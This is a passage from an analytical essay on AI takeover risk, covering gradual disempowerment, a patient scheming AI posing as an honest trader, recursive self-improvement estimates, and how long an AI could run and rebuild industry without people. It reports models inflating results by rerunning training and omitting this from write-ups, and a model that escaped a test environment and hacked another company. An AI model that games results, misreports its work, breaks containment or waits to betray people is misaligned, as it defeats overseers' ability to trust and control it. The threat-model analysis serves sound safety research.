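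Competition would drive the change, because a firm that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that let AI decide. Students would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, leaving employers with even fewer people to hire. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. AI would also produce more of what people read and watch. Companies that profited from these changes could spend the money on shaping politics and public opinion.

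People might not notice that they are losing power, because they could be getting richer. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses the term *relative disempowerment* for cases where people grow wealthier but have less and less influence over the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer afford necessities, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds this much less convincing than the danger from AIs that seek power. Wages would disappear, but people would still own the companies, land and computers, so if AIs earned nothing, all income would go to those owners, who could have AIs invest it. Most people might lose their influence, but Davidson can't see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose theirs unless their AIs were misaligned. There would be only a few dozen of these leaders,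 and they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and strong reasons to cooperate. He guesses that a world where AIs do as they are told and everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among humans.

Kulveit (2025) complains in *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* that critics defend each institution by relying on another. They say the state can regulate the economy and culture can restrain the state, but in Kulveit's view all three would need people less at the same time. Replying to Davidson, Kulveit noted that owners depend on a government to enforce their rights, and that formal authority can outlast real power. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, though he has very little say in how it is spent. Another participant objected that British kings gave up their powers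 after a civil war, an execution and a revolution. The example shows that a ruler can keep a title after losing power, but not that this happens without conflict.

Davidson is more convincing about the people at the top. For everyone else, it may matter little whether control passes to machines or to a few dozen owners of machines. His reply also raises a problem for Barnett, Assadi, and Salib and Goldstein, because human owners receive all the income only if AIs can't keep what they earn. Giving AIs property might make them less likely to attack, but it would also let them accumulate the wealth that people were relying on to stay in charge. Davidson thinks taxes on AI earnings could solve this, but that again depends on the state continuing to side with people.

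Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that the decline looks too smooth. In these scenarios each change makes the next one worse, and hardly anybody fights back. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do, just as customers who fear that a sound bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Protest, political conflict or a split between countries could stop or redirect the process well before machines replaced everyone. The criticism is fair, although *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons why resistance might fail. Conflict could also make things worse if a government that no longer trusted its citizens came to rely on AI to control them.

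### What people would see beforehand

| View | Early signs | Signs that control is slipping away |
|---|---|---|
| Patient takeover | Helpful AIs, fast automation, scattered misbehaviour by AIs that don't wait | Machines that can run and defend an economy without people |
| Lasting trade | Helpful AIs, fast automation, AIs that earn and save if the law allows it | AIs own most of the wealth, but keep to the law even when they could safely break it |
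| Gradual disempowerment | Workers' share of income falls while the economy grows | Voters and leaders approve decisions they no longer shape |

Rodriguez and Cox's summary mentions an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and hacked another company while looking for the answers to the test. This was a serious failure of control, but the model showed little patience, since it risked exposure for a better score. Incidents like this might lead people to tighten their safeguards, but they reveal much less about AIs that are willing to wait. Karnofsky warns that revolts can begin very soon after the rebels see that they could win. Davidson is more hopeful about gradual disempowerment, because people would have years to study the problem and respond as it developed.

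As long as AIs needed people, an AI planning a patient takeover would look like an honest trading partner, since both would keep their promises. Suppose we initially think the two are equally likely, the honest trader never breaks a deal, and the schemer breaks one in 10,000 on average. After 1,000 deals without a breach, the chance that the AI is a schemer would fall only from 50% to about 47.5%.

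A better test would be to see what an AI does when it believes it could get away with a betrayal. People can try this on a small scale, but an AI that turns down a small theft might only be waiting for a chance at a larger one. An AI that exposed another AI's plot would give stronger evidence of loyalty, though it might just be removing a rival.

The two views could describe the same AI at different times, if it traded with people while their work was worth buying and seized their property afterwards. If it hadn't planned the seizure while it was trading, even a perfect way of reading its intentions during those years would have given us no warning.

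## How fast AI can improve itself

How quickly AI improves partly determines how much warning people would get before an AI stopped needing them. It also affects whether one AI could gain a very large lead, since an AI that improved itself ever faster might leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky's 2008 equation was compatible with any speed. Economists have since developed a version whose terms researchers can try to measure.

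### A model of the loop

Let *S* be software efficiency, so that when *S* doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train an AI of a given ability. Let *R* be research effort. Then

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

The constant *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ accounts for the work that people often duplicate when they work in parallel. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls it the "stepping-on-toes parameter". If λ is 0.7, doubling research effort makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *S* slows growth by about 30% unless research effort increases.

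Now suppose that AI does all the research. Doubling *S* might then double *R* as well, since the same chips could do the work of twice as many AI researchers. With *R* in proportion to *S*, the equation becomes

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *S*^(λ − β)

where *k* is another constant. Growth speeds up as *S* rises only if λ is larger than β, or in other words if *r* = λ/β exceeds 1. Each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last one. The final column below assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

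| λ | β | *r* | Time for each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.87 times the last | 35 months |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | Same as the last | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.15 times the last | 121 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. In the top row, efficiency would become infinite in less than four years. That is impossible, so something outside the model would have to slow the growth first. Even in this accelerating case, the thousandfold gain takes almost three years. For ten doublings to fit into four weeks, as FOOM might require, the first would have to take less than five days. An *r* above 1 is therefore a condition for an intelligence explosion, but it is little help in predicting how long one would take.

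The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It treats research effort as a single quantity, although AI companies need both researchers and chips for experiments, and chips can't be copied the way software can. It also treats progress as if it only added more researchers of the same quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two effects of better technology: more research from each chip, and a smaller share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect could matter a great deal, because research tasks depend on each other and one that still needs a person can hold up the rest.

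λ and β can also change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts" that end when AI runs out of things it can improve. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55% of the original. Further improvements to it can't bring the total below 50%, so progress would look explosive for a while and then stop.

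### Measuring the strength of the loop

The history of AI research gives a rough estimate of *r*. If *S* grows at a steady rate, the rise in *R* must exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so *r* equals the growth rate of *S* divided by the growth rate of *R*. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, which gives an *r* of about 1, the boundary value.

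Small changes in the inputs move *r* above or below 1. The estimates of efficiency growth they collect include 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at the largest scale, and tenfold a year for the whole process. If research effort tripled in both cases, *r* would be 0.8 with the first figure and 2.1 with the second. I would not read much into the central estimate of 1.

An *r* of 1 keeps growth steady only if research effort rises as fast as efficiency does. To check this, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They calculate that the loop speeds up only if each point makes AI research about 15% more productive.

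Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the productivity gain per point has recently been closer to 9%. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, so doubling efficiency would increase research effort by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, which would make the loop weaker still. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from possibly no help to a lot of help, so the latest points probably raised productivity more than the first ones.

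A better measure would compare similar people using different models, as Cotra's group, METR, has begun to do. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task, and a script's running time is unusually easy to measure. But repeating the experiment with each new model could show whether the gain per point is rising.

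### What METR found at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or three times that rate would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

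The headline figure from the main public measurement is uncertain. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise unchanged progress. The unreleased models make the acceleration look sustained.

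It is harder to establish how much AI contributed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the result. But a new training method could also speed up progress. Epoch AI had earlier found that three of four measures of AI ability accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025 too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

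If METR is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. An AI's ability depends on algorithms and training compute. If the two had contributed equally and only algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour. If these matter equally, labour has to become nine times as productive to triple the rate of discovery. After allowing for the easy ideas that Anthropic has already used up, Cotra estimates a tenfold gain in labour productivity, though this figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

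The agreement between those two numbers is encouraging, but the calculation assumes that labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If it can't, a tenfold gain in labour would have caused much less of the acceleration, and something else must have caused more.

Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. The forecasting firm FutureSearch reported that, according to Argon's model card, the model had not reached either of DeepMind's warning levels for automating or accelerating AI research. Yet in late November The News International reported an interview in which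 Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains.

These statements can both be true. Research effort has to keep growing to hold progress steady, so AI could do more and more of the work while its abilities improved at the same rate as before. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of newer models. Either way, the fact that AI is a major factor in a company's gains is not evidence that the gains are coming faster.

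### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

Companies can run more AI researchers as software improves, but they still need chips to test further improvements. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Suppose labour and chips are equally important at first, and AI then multiplies labour a hundredfold while the number of chips stays fixed. Total research effort would change as follows.

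| σ | What more labour can do about a lack of chips | Total research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | Very little | 2 times |
| 1 | Make up for some of it | 10 times |
| 2 | Make up for much of it | 30 times |

When σ is 1, research effort rises with the square root of labour. Growth then speeds up only if *r* exceeds 2, so a loop that looked self-sustaining when labour and chips grew together could slow down if only labour grew.

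Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, labour and chips were good substitutes. The second, which accounted for the growing scale of the experiments that leading companies need to run, gave a σ close to 0. The results depend heavily on whether researchers can use small experiments to predict the outcomes of large ones.

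Companies use a lot of chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its research compute on final training runs in 2024 and the rest on experiments. AIs that do research also run on chips, so running more of them leaves fewer chips for testing their ideas. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

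Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the Anthropic result rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, under which additional labour would have made little difference. More labour seems to have roughly doubled the pace of progress, although the growth in chips had not accelerated. Davidson still thinks a shortage could slow progress later, and calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

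That is a fair reading if AI caused most of the speed-up, but Anthropic's supply of chips kept growing while AI added labour, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen if the supply stopped growing. The distinction matters most for the fastest scenarios. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. At that rate it would grow more than tenfold during a two-year takeoff but only about 10% during a four-week one, so FOOM would have to happen with almost exactly the chips that already existed.

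Some better algorithms may work only on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which algorithms get so far ahead of the available computing power that further improvements have no effect until the company buys more. But they also suggest that software might keep improving on a fixed supply of chips. Developers have had little reason to look for algorithms that suit one, because they have always expected to have more chips next year, and AI researchers could look for them if they had to.

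I think the evidence suggests that a bottleneck is more likely to slow the loop than to prevent it from starting. AI progress could still speed up a lot. Davidson expects full automation to make it two or three times as fast, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating.

### Cotra's milestones and the new forecasts

Cotra's scale runs from adequacy through parity to supremacy. Farming has not reached adequacy, because tractors would stand idle without people, while computer chess is at supremacy, since a human partner can only make the program play worse.

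Earlier in 2026, Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy, the point at which AIs can just manage the research on their own, but was very close. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity (when AI matters more to the research than people do) a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. She thought the later steps would come faster because, at parity, millions of AIs would be working on better AI. We might not notice adequacy when it arrives, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely manage it.

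Cotra's forecasts for software had already proved too cautious. In January she expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours, up from about five hours at that point. By March, when she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, though there were so few long tasks to test it on that the true value could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. After METR's report on Anthropic, she wrote that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year.

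The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, revised its forecasts just as sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, defined roughly as the point where a company would rather keep its AIs than a team of the world's best human researchers. This milestone is close to Cotra's parity. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

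The group used several methods, and most of them pointed to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But these methods rely on much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. One method takes the group's existing model and keeps only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of that model had put the chance of a speed-up that large at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish why the model had been so wrong. Until they can, its dates for later milestones deserve less confidence.

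### How AI does on open-ended research

The forecasts assume that AI will learn to do the parts of research that people still do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) tested whether AI could invent something as useful as a recent human discovery. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced it. Each model had to invent a new method that beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

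Sol's method seemed to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown and removed improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out. A company that automated its research with such models would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time it had saved.

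The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 did better, but probably because they had learned about the human method during training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method without acknowledging the source, while Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one. However, the test involved only one human discovery, which was a successful one, and most human researchers trying to invent a training method in the same time would fail too.

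A second study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors, who graded the results, rejected both. Although two papers are too few to give a success rate, the results suggest that competent engineering can hide weak research from anyone who doesn't know the subject well.

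METR has since found a similar weakness. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but did worse on those that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Ordinary office work is also harder for the best models than their test scores suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

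Some evidence, however, suggests that AI could speed up its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Companies are also giving AI larger pieces of work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol, given a brief prompt, chose the settings and processors for the later training of another OpenAI model and ran the training script. This is useful automation, but running a training process is easier than inventing one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

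### What the mathematical proofs add

These failures are surprising when AI has solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day. Checking a proof's steps does not reveal which ideas to try, so success on this scale is strong evidence that AI can plan and invent as well as calculate.

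But mathematics gives an AI two advantages that most research does not. Somebody else has already chosen a worthwhile question, and a computer can reliably tell a correct proof from an incorrect one. In October, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 mathematics problems. A system that fails nine times out of ten is still very valuable if people can quickly find the successes, but much less so if they have to repeat an expensive experiment to find out which results are real. Rerunning a proof checker doesn't make a false proof pass, whereas the models in Epoch AI's test could improve their scores by exploiting chance.

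Erdil and Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, argued in a 2025 podcast that people overrate mathematics as a sign of general ability because so few people are good at it. Abilities that almost everyone has, such as adapting a plan when something goes wrong, may be harder to automate because evolution has had longer to refine them. Erdil admitted underestimating progress in mathematics, and AI agents have improved enormously since then. But the contrast between progress in mathematics and results on the tests of open-ended research suggests that the two kinds of ability still don't improve together.

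The proofs are relevant to self-improvement because much AI research resembles mathematics more than it resembles choosing a research programme. Making a program run faster or reducing the computing power needed for a given score has a measurable result. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a "narrow" acceleration more likely in the near term, with AI improving quickly at software, mathematics and improving algorithms, but more slowly at messier work. This self-improvement might slow to a stop once AI had made the improvements that were easiest to measure. It could also lead to a way for AI to learn new skills from far fewer examples, which would broaden the progress to other kinds of work.

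An AI that had improved only at checkable tasks might be an exceptional programmer and still be poor at judging people or managing a long project in an unfamiliar setting. It could be very dangerous without being better than people at everything it would have to do to take over by itself.

### Fast progress and one project's lead

All of this could happen without any single AI getting far ahead. METR estimates a 1.4-fold speed-up across all developers and a 1.9-fold speed-up for Anthropic, which might mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead of the others. METR says the gap could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

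An accelerating loop would make any lead more valuable. Suppose a rival stays four months behind and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, as in the table at the start. With an *r* of 1.4, the leader's software is about 1.5 times as efficient as the rival's at first, and 4.4 times as efficient after ten doublings. With an *r* of 0.78, the advantage shrinks from 1.7 times to 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues warn that companies that differ only slightly in technical skill could end up with very different amounts of power. A fourfold advantage in efficiency would still be far from enough to defeat everyone else together, especially if the rivals have more chips between them.

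The calculation also assumes that the rival never catches up. Hanson's argument that improvements spread between projects applies to this loop as much as to older technology, unless the leader can keep its methods secret. Anthropic is trying to do so, and told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes rivals could use what it has learned. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. In that case, an intelligence explosion that began inside one company would soon continue in several, each with its own AIs.

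## How long AI could run, and rebuild, without people

However fast an AI improves itself, it runs on chips that wear out and electricity that people supply. The second step of the argument for a lone takeover is that an AI could do without those people. To test this, suppose everyone vanished tomorrow. The AI would survive only if it could build a replacement industry before its existing machines failed. Engineers know a fair amount about how long the machines would last, but estimates of how long rebuilding would take are mostly guesswork.

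### Electricity

The grid would probably fail within a day. Una, a power-plant engineer, estimated in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails* how long North American power plants would run if their staff suddenly disappeared. Una was answering a reader of the Straight Dope column, and also asked nuclear operators and gas experts. The figures for diesel and solar power come from National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013), which is about local power networks.

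| Power source | Running time without staff | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | Nobody refills the fuel bunkers or answers alarms |
| Natural gas | 1 to 3 days | Pipelines lose pressure |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Something needs an operator's response |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment fails |
| Diesel backup generators | 1 or 2 days | Fuel runs out and nobody checks the oil |
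| Local solar network with batteries | Days, perhaps years | Parts wear out |

The grid would fail before many of the plants on it, because each plant that shuts down puts more strain on the rest. In the August 2003 blackout, more than 265 power plants failed within a few hours, even with operators trying to contain it. Una guessed that with nobody at work, blackouts would start within four to six hours and most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24. After a week, hardly any site would still have power.

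These estimates are old and come from one engineer. Coal supplied about half of US electricity when Una wrote and supplies far less today. But gas has replaced much of it, and gas plants would also lose their fuel within days.

Electricity could last much longer if operators had warning. Una thought they could split the grid into small independent pieces and stop supplying most customers. Hydroelectric plants could then run until an essential part wore out, nuclear plants for a year or more before refuelling, and coal plants for six months or more at reduced output. These estimates assume that some skilled staff remain. An AI would need machines that could do their work, but it would have months instead of hours to find a solution.

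Solar power needs no fuel, but it could run only a small part of today's AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), that hardware draws over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City. That is roughly 670 watts per H100 equivalent. The panels on one house could run a few of these chips in daylight, but a cluster of 10,000 would need a solar farm.

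### Cooling and chips

Cooling stops when the power goes out. Modern chips switch themselves off when they overheat, so a broken pump would normally halt a machine without destroying it. Over the years, though, heat greatly affects how long chips last.

Google has said that it has eight-year-old AI chips still running at full use. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired a server of A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the common claim that AI chips last three years at most to a tweet in which an investor quoted an anonymous Google architect, probably from a paid interview.

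Other common figures don't distinguish between how long chips work and how long companies keep them. Epoch AI assumes that AI chips typically last three to six years. Amazon writes off its AI hardware over five years, according to Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman on hardware ambitions, Trainium demand, AI and jobs*. But companies often replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. An AI that couldn't buy new chips would keep the old ones until they broke.

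The best long-run evidence comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) tracks the machine's 18,688 graphics processors (GPUs) over six years. By Goedecke's reading, more than 95% of the GPUs in the coolest section of each cabinet lasted three years. After six years, over 90% of those closest to the cold air still worked, compared with a little over 60% of those furthest from it.

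An AI without people might not do as well, because Titan had technicians. They had to rework its GPUs three times, twice to fix the mechanical assembly and once to fix the circuit boards. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the study, GPUs began failing in 2016 because silver sulphide was corroding a resistor on each board. The resistor was a tiny, cheap part that nobody had worried about, and the processors themselves were fine.

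Newer systems also need frequent repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report that 2–5% of the hardware in the company's AI clusters failed each month, and that many of these failures needed the manufacturer's help. Without any repairs, a 2% monthly failure rate would leave 23% of the hardware working after six years, and a 5% rate would leave about 2.5%. These figures are too pessimistic as a forecast, because an AI with even a few capable robots could fix some faults and reuse good parts from dead machines. It would also start with far more hardware than it needed to survive. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), based on two and a half years of errors in one large system, projects that bigger systems would need only 5–20% spare capacity to cover GPU failures while people keep making repairs.

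### Robots, mines and unwritten skills

Robots would have to do the repairs, and they break too. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours before a joint fails, and the repair takes another robot 20 hours. The fleet then spends a fifth of its working time repairing its own robots. If the repair takes 100 hours, the robots have no time left for anything else, however many of them there are.

They would also run short of parts. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) identifies high-precision reducers as the scarcest component of a humanoid robot. A reducer is a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement, and a humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly for research or marketing. They also made about 570,000 robotic arms, which are much more useful in a factory but can't walk to a broken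 machine.

Mines would stop immediately, but an AI could go without them for some time because cities contain plenty of steel, copper and glass. It would need mines again when it ran out of chips to salvage and had to make new ones. By then many deep mines would have flooded.

Any skill that nobody had recorded would disappear along with the people. Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which setting stops a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra expects companies to have trained AIs on much of this work by then, and says AIs might be clever enough to rediscover the rest by trial and error. That could be right, but an AI in this position would be short of the time and spare parts that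 trial and error uses up.

### One AI, one solar panel and two robots

Byrnes thinks the AI would have plenty of time. He expects a future kind of AI to match a person while running on a single gaming graphics card. A critic commented on his essay that stories of rapid takeover take logistics for granted. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth suddenly dies, leaving one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a solar-powered chip, with two remote-controlled robots.

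As the robots salvage chips and solar panels, the AI can run more copies of itself, and the robots can build more robots from scrap. Byrnes questioned whether anything would break within weeks. Solar panels can last 30 years, and he thought chips could last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. If one robot failed, the other could repair it. Students had already built clumsy robots for $20,000 that could vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control.

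He accepted that the AI would need a long time to make chips, but thought it could use a much simpler method than ours. The most advanced chip plants print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complicated machines in the world. Electron-beam machines can draw even finer patterns and are far easier to build, but they work very slowly. No company would fill enormous warehouses with millions of them, but an AI with no competitors and no deadline might.

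The critic said that the power supply would fail within two weeks, and that unless AIs had already automated the economy, they would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. People have already used up the most accessible resources, and the surviving AIs would have a tiny fraction of modern civilisation's computing power.

Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need the grid. The critic, who had missed this, then agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains from nothing, though painfully and slowly.

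So most of the disagreement was about how much computing an AI needs. An AI that fits on a gaming card can run on rooftop solar power, and ordinary houses contain spare cards. The critic was thinking of an AI that needs a data centre, which would lose power if the grid failed. Byrnes mentioned elsewhere that some people expect controlling one robot to take 10,000 high-end chips, and he acknowledged that the robots might then run out of chips before they could make more. Today's leading models are in between, because running one copy takes a group of linked data-centre chips. That is far less computing than training the model took, but much more than a gaming card provides.

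The concession also doesn't settle how long rebuilding would take. The critic didn't calculate the 300-year figure, and Byrnes gave none. In a separate discussion of a version that starts with a single robot, a sceptic suspected that the process would never get going, because each robot built from scrap would be less precise and reliable than the last, and the work would wear down the original. An accident could also leave an AI that had two robots with only one. The thought experiment would be much more convincing if it started with a thousand robots.

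### How much hardware would be left

A simple model shows how the two lengths of time interact. If chips fail at a constant rate and last *L* years on average, and the AI needs *T* years before it can make new ones, the share of chips still working when it succeeds is

e^(−*T*/*L*)

The evidence above allows a wide range for *L*. IBM's failure rates imply an average of two to four years if nobody makes repairs. Titan's survival rates at six years imply roughly 12 to 57 years, but Titan had technicians to maintain it. The table uses values of 6 and 20 years and starts with 15 million H100-class chips. The last two columns show how many AI workers those chips could run if each worker needed one chip, as Byrnes expects, or 10,000 chips.

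| Average life *L* | Rebuilding time *T* | Share left | Workers at 1 chip each | Workers at 10,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 10 years | 61% | 9.1 million | 910 |
| 6 years | 10 years | 19% | 2.8 million | 280 |
| 20 years | 30 years | 22% | 3.3 million | 330 |
| 6 years | 30 years | 0.7% | 100,000 | 10 |

The AI keeps a large workforce even in the bottom row if one chip can run a worker, but it would have only ten workers to restart the chip industry if each one needs 10,000 chips. If rebuilding took 300 years, the low end of the critic's range, about five of the original 15 million chips would still work, even with an average life of 20 years.

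The model may underestimate how long the AI could last, because it assumes that every chip runs at once. If chips aged only while in use, an AI that ran a tenth of them at a time could make the stock last about ten times as long. Chips in storage do deteriorate, however, and Titan's resistors failed because of a chemical reaction that might well continue in a warehouse. The model also assumes that old chips are no more likely to fail than new ones, which becomes less plausible as the decades pass.

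A larger problem is that a chip is useless by itself. Suppose, using invented lifetimes, that a server needs a processor that lasts 20 years on average, a power supply that lasts 10 and a fan that lasts 5. After ten years, 61% of the processors, 37% of the power supplies and 14% of the fans still work, but only about 3% of the servers have all three working. By swapping parts between broken servers, robots could get at most 14% of the servers running, because they would run out of working fans.

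This is why the number of working servers depends on the scarcest part. Doubling the number of processors wouldn't get one more server running. Learning to make fans would raise the share of servers running to 37%, and then the power supplies would run out first. Fans are easy to make, so an AI with basic workshops could probably deal with many of these shortages one by one. It would fail if its stock of an essential part ran out before it learned to make the part or do without it. That part would most likely be advanced chips, since making them requires a long chain of other machines.

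### Cotra and Lee on when AI could manage alone

Byrnes's scenario starts with a handful of robots in the ruins, whereas Cotra and Lee, in their 2026 conversation, mostly discussed a world in which companies have already automated a great deal before anything happens to people. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, and in January she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might happen within five. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

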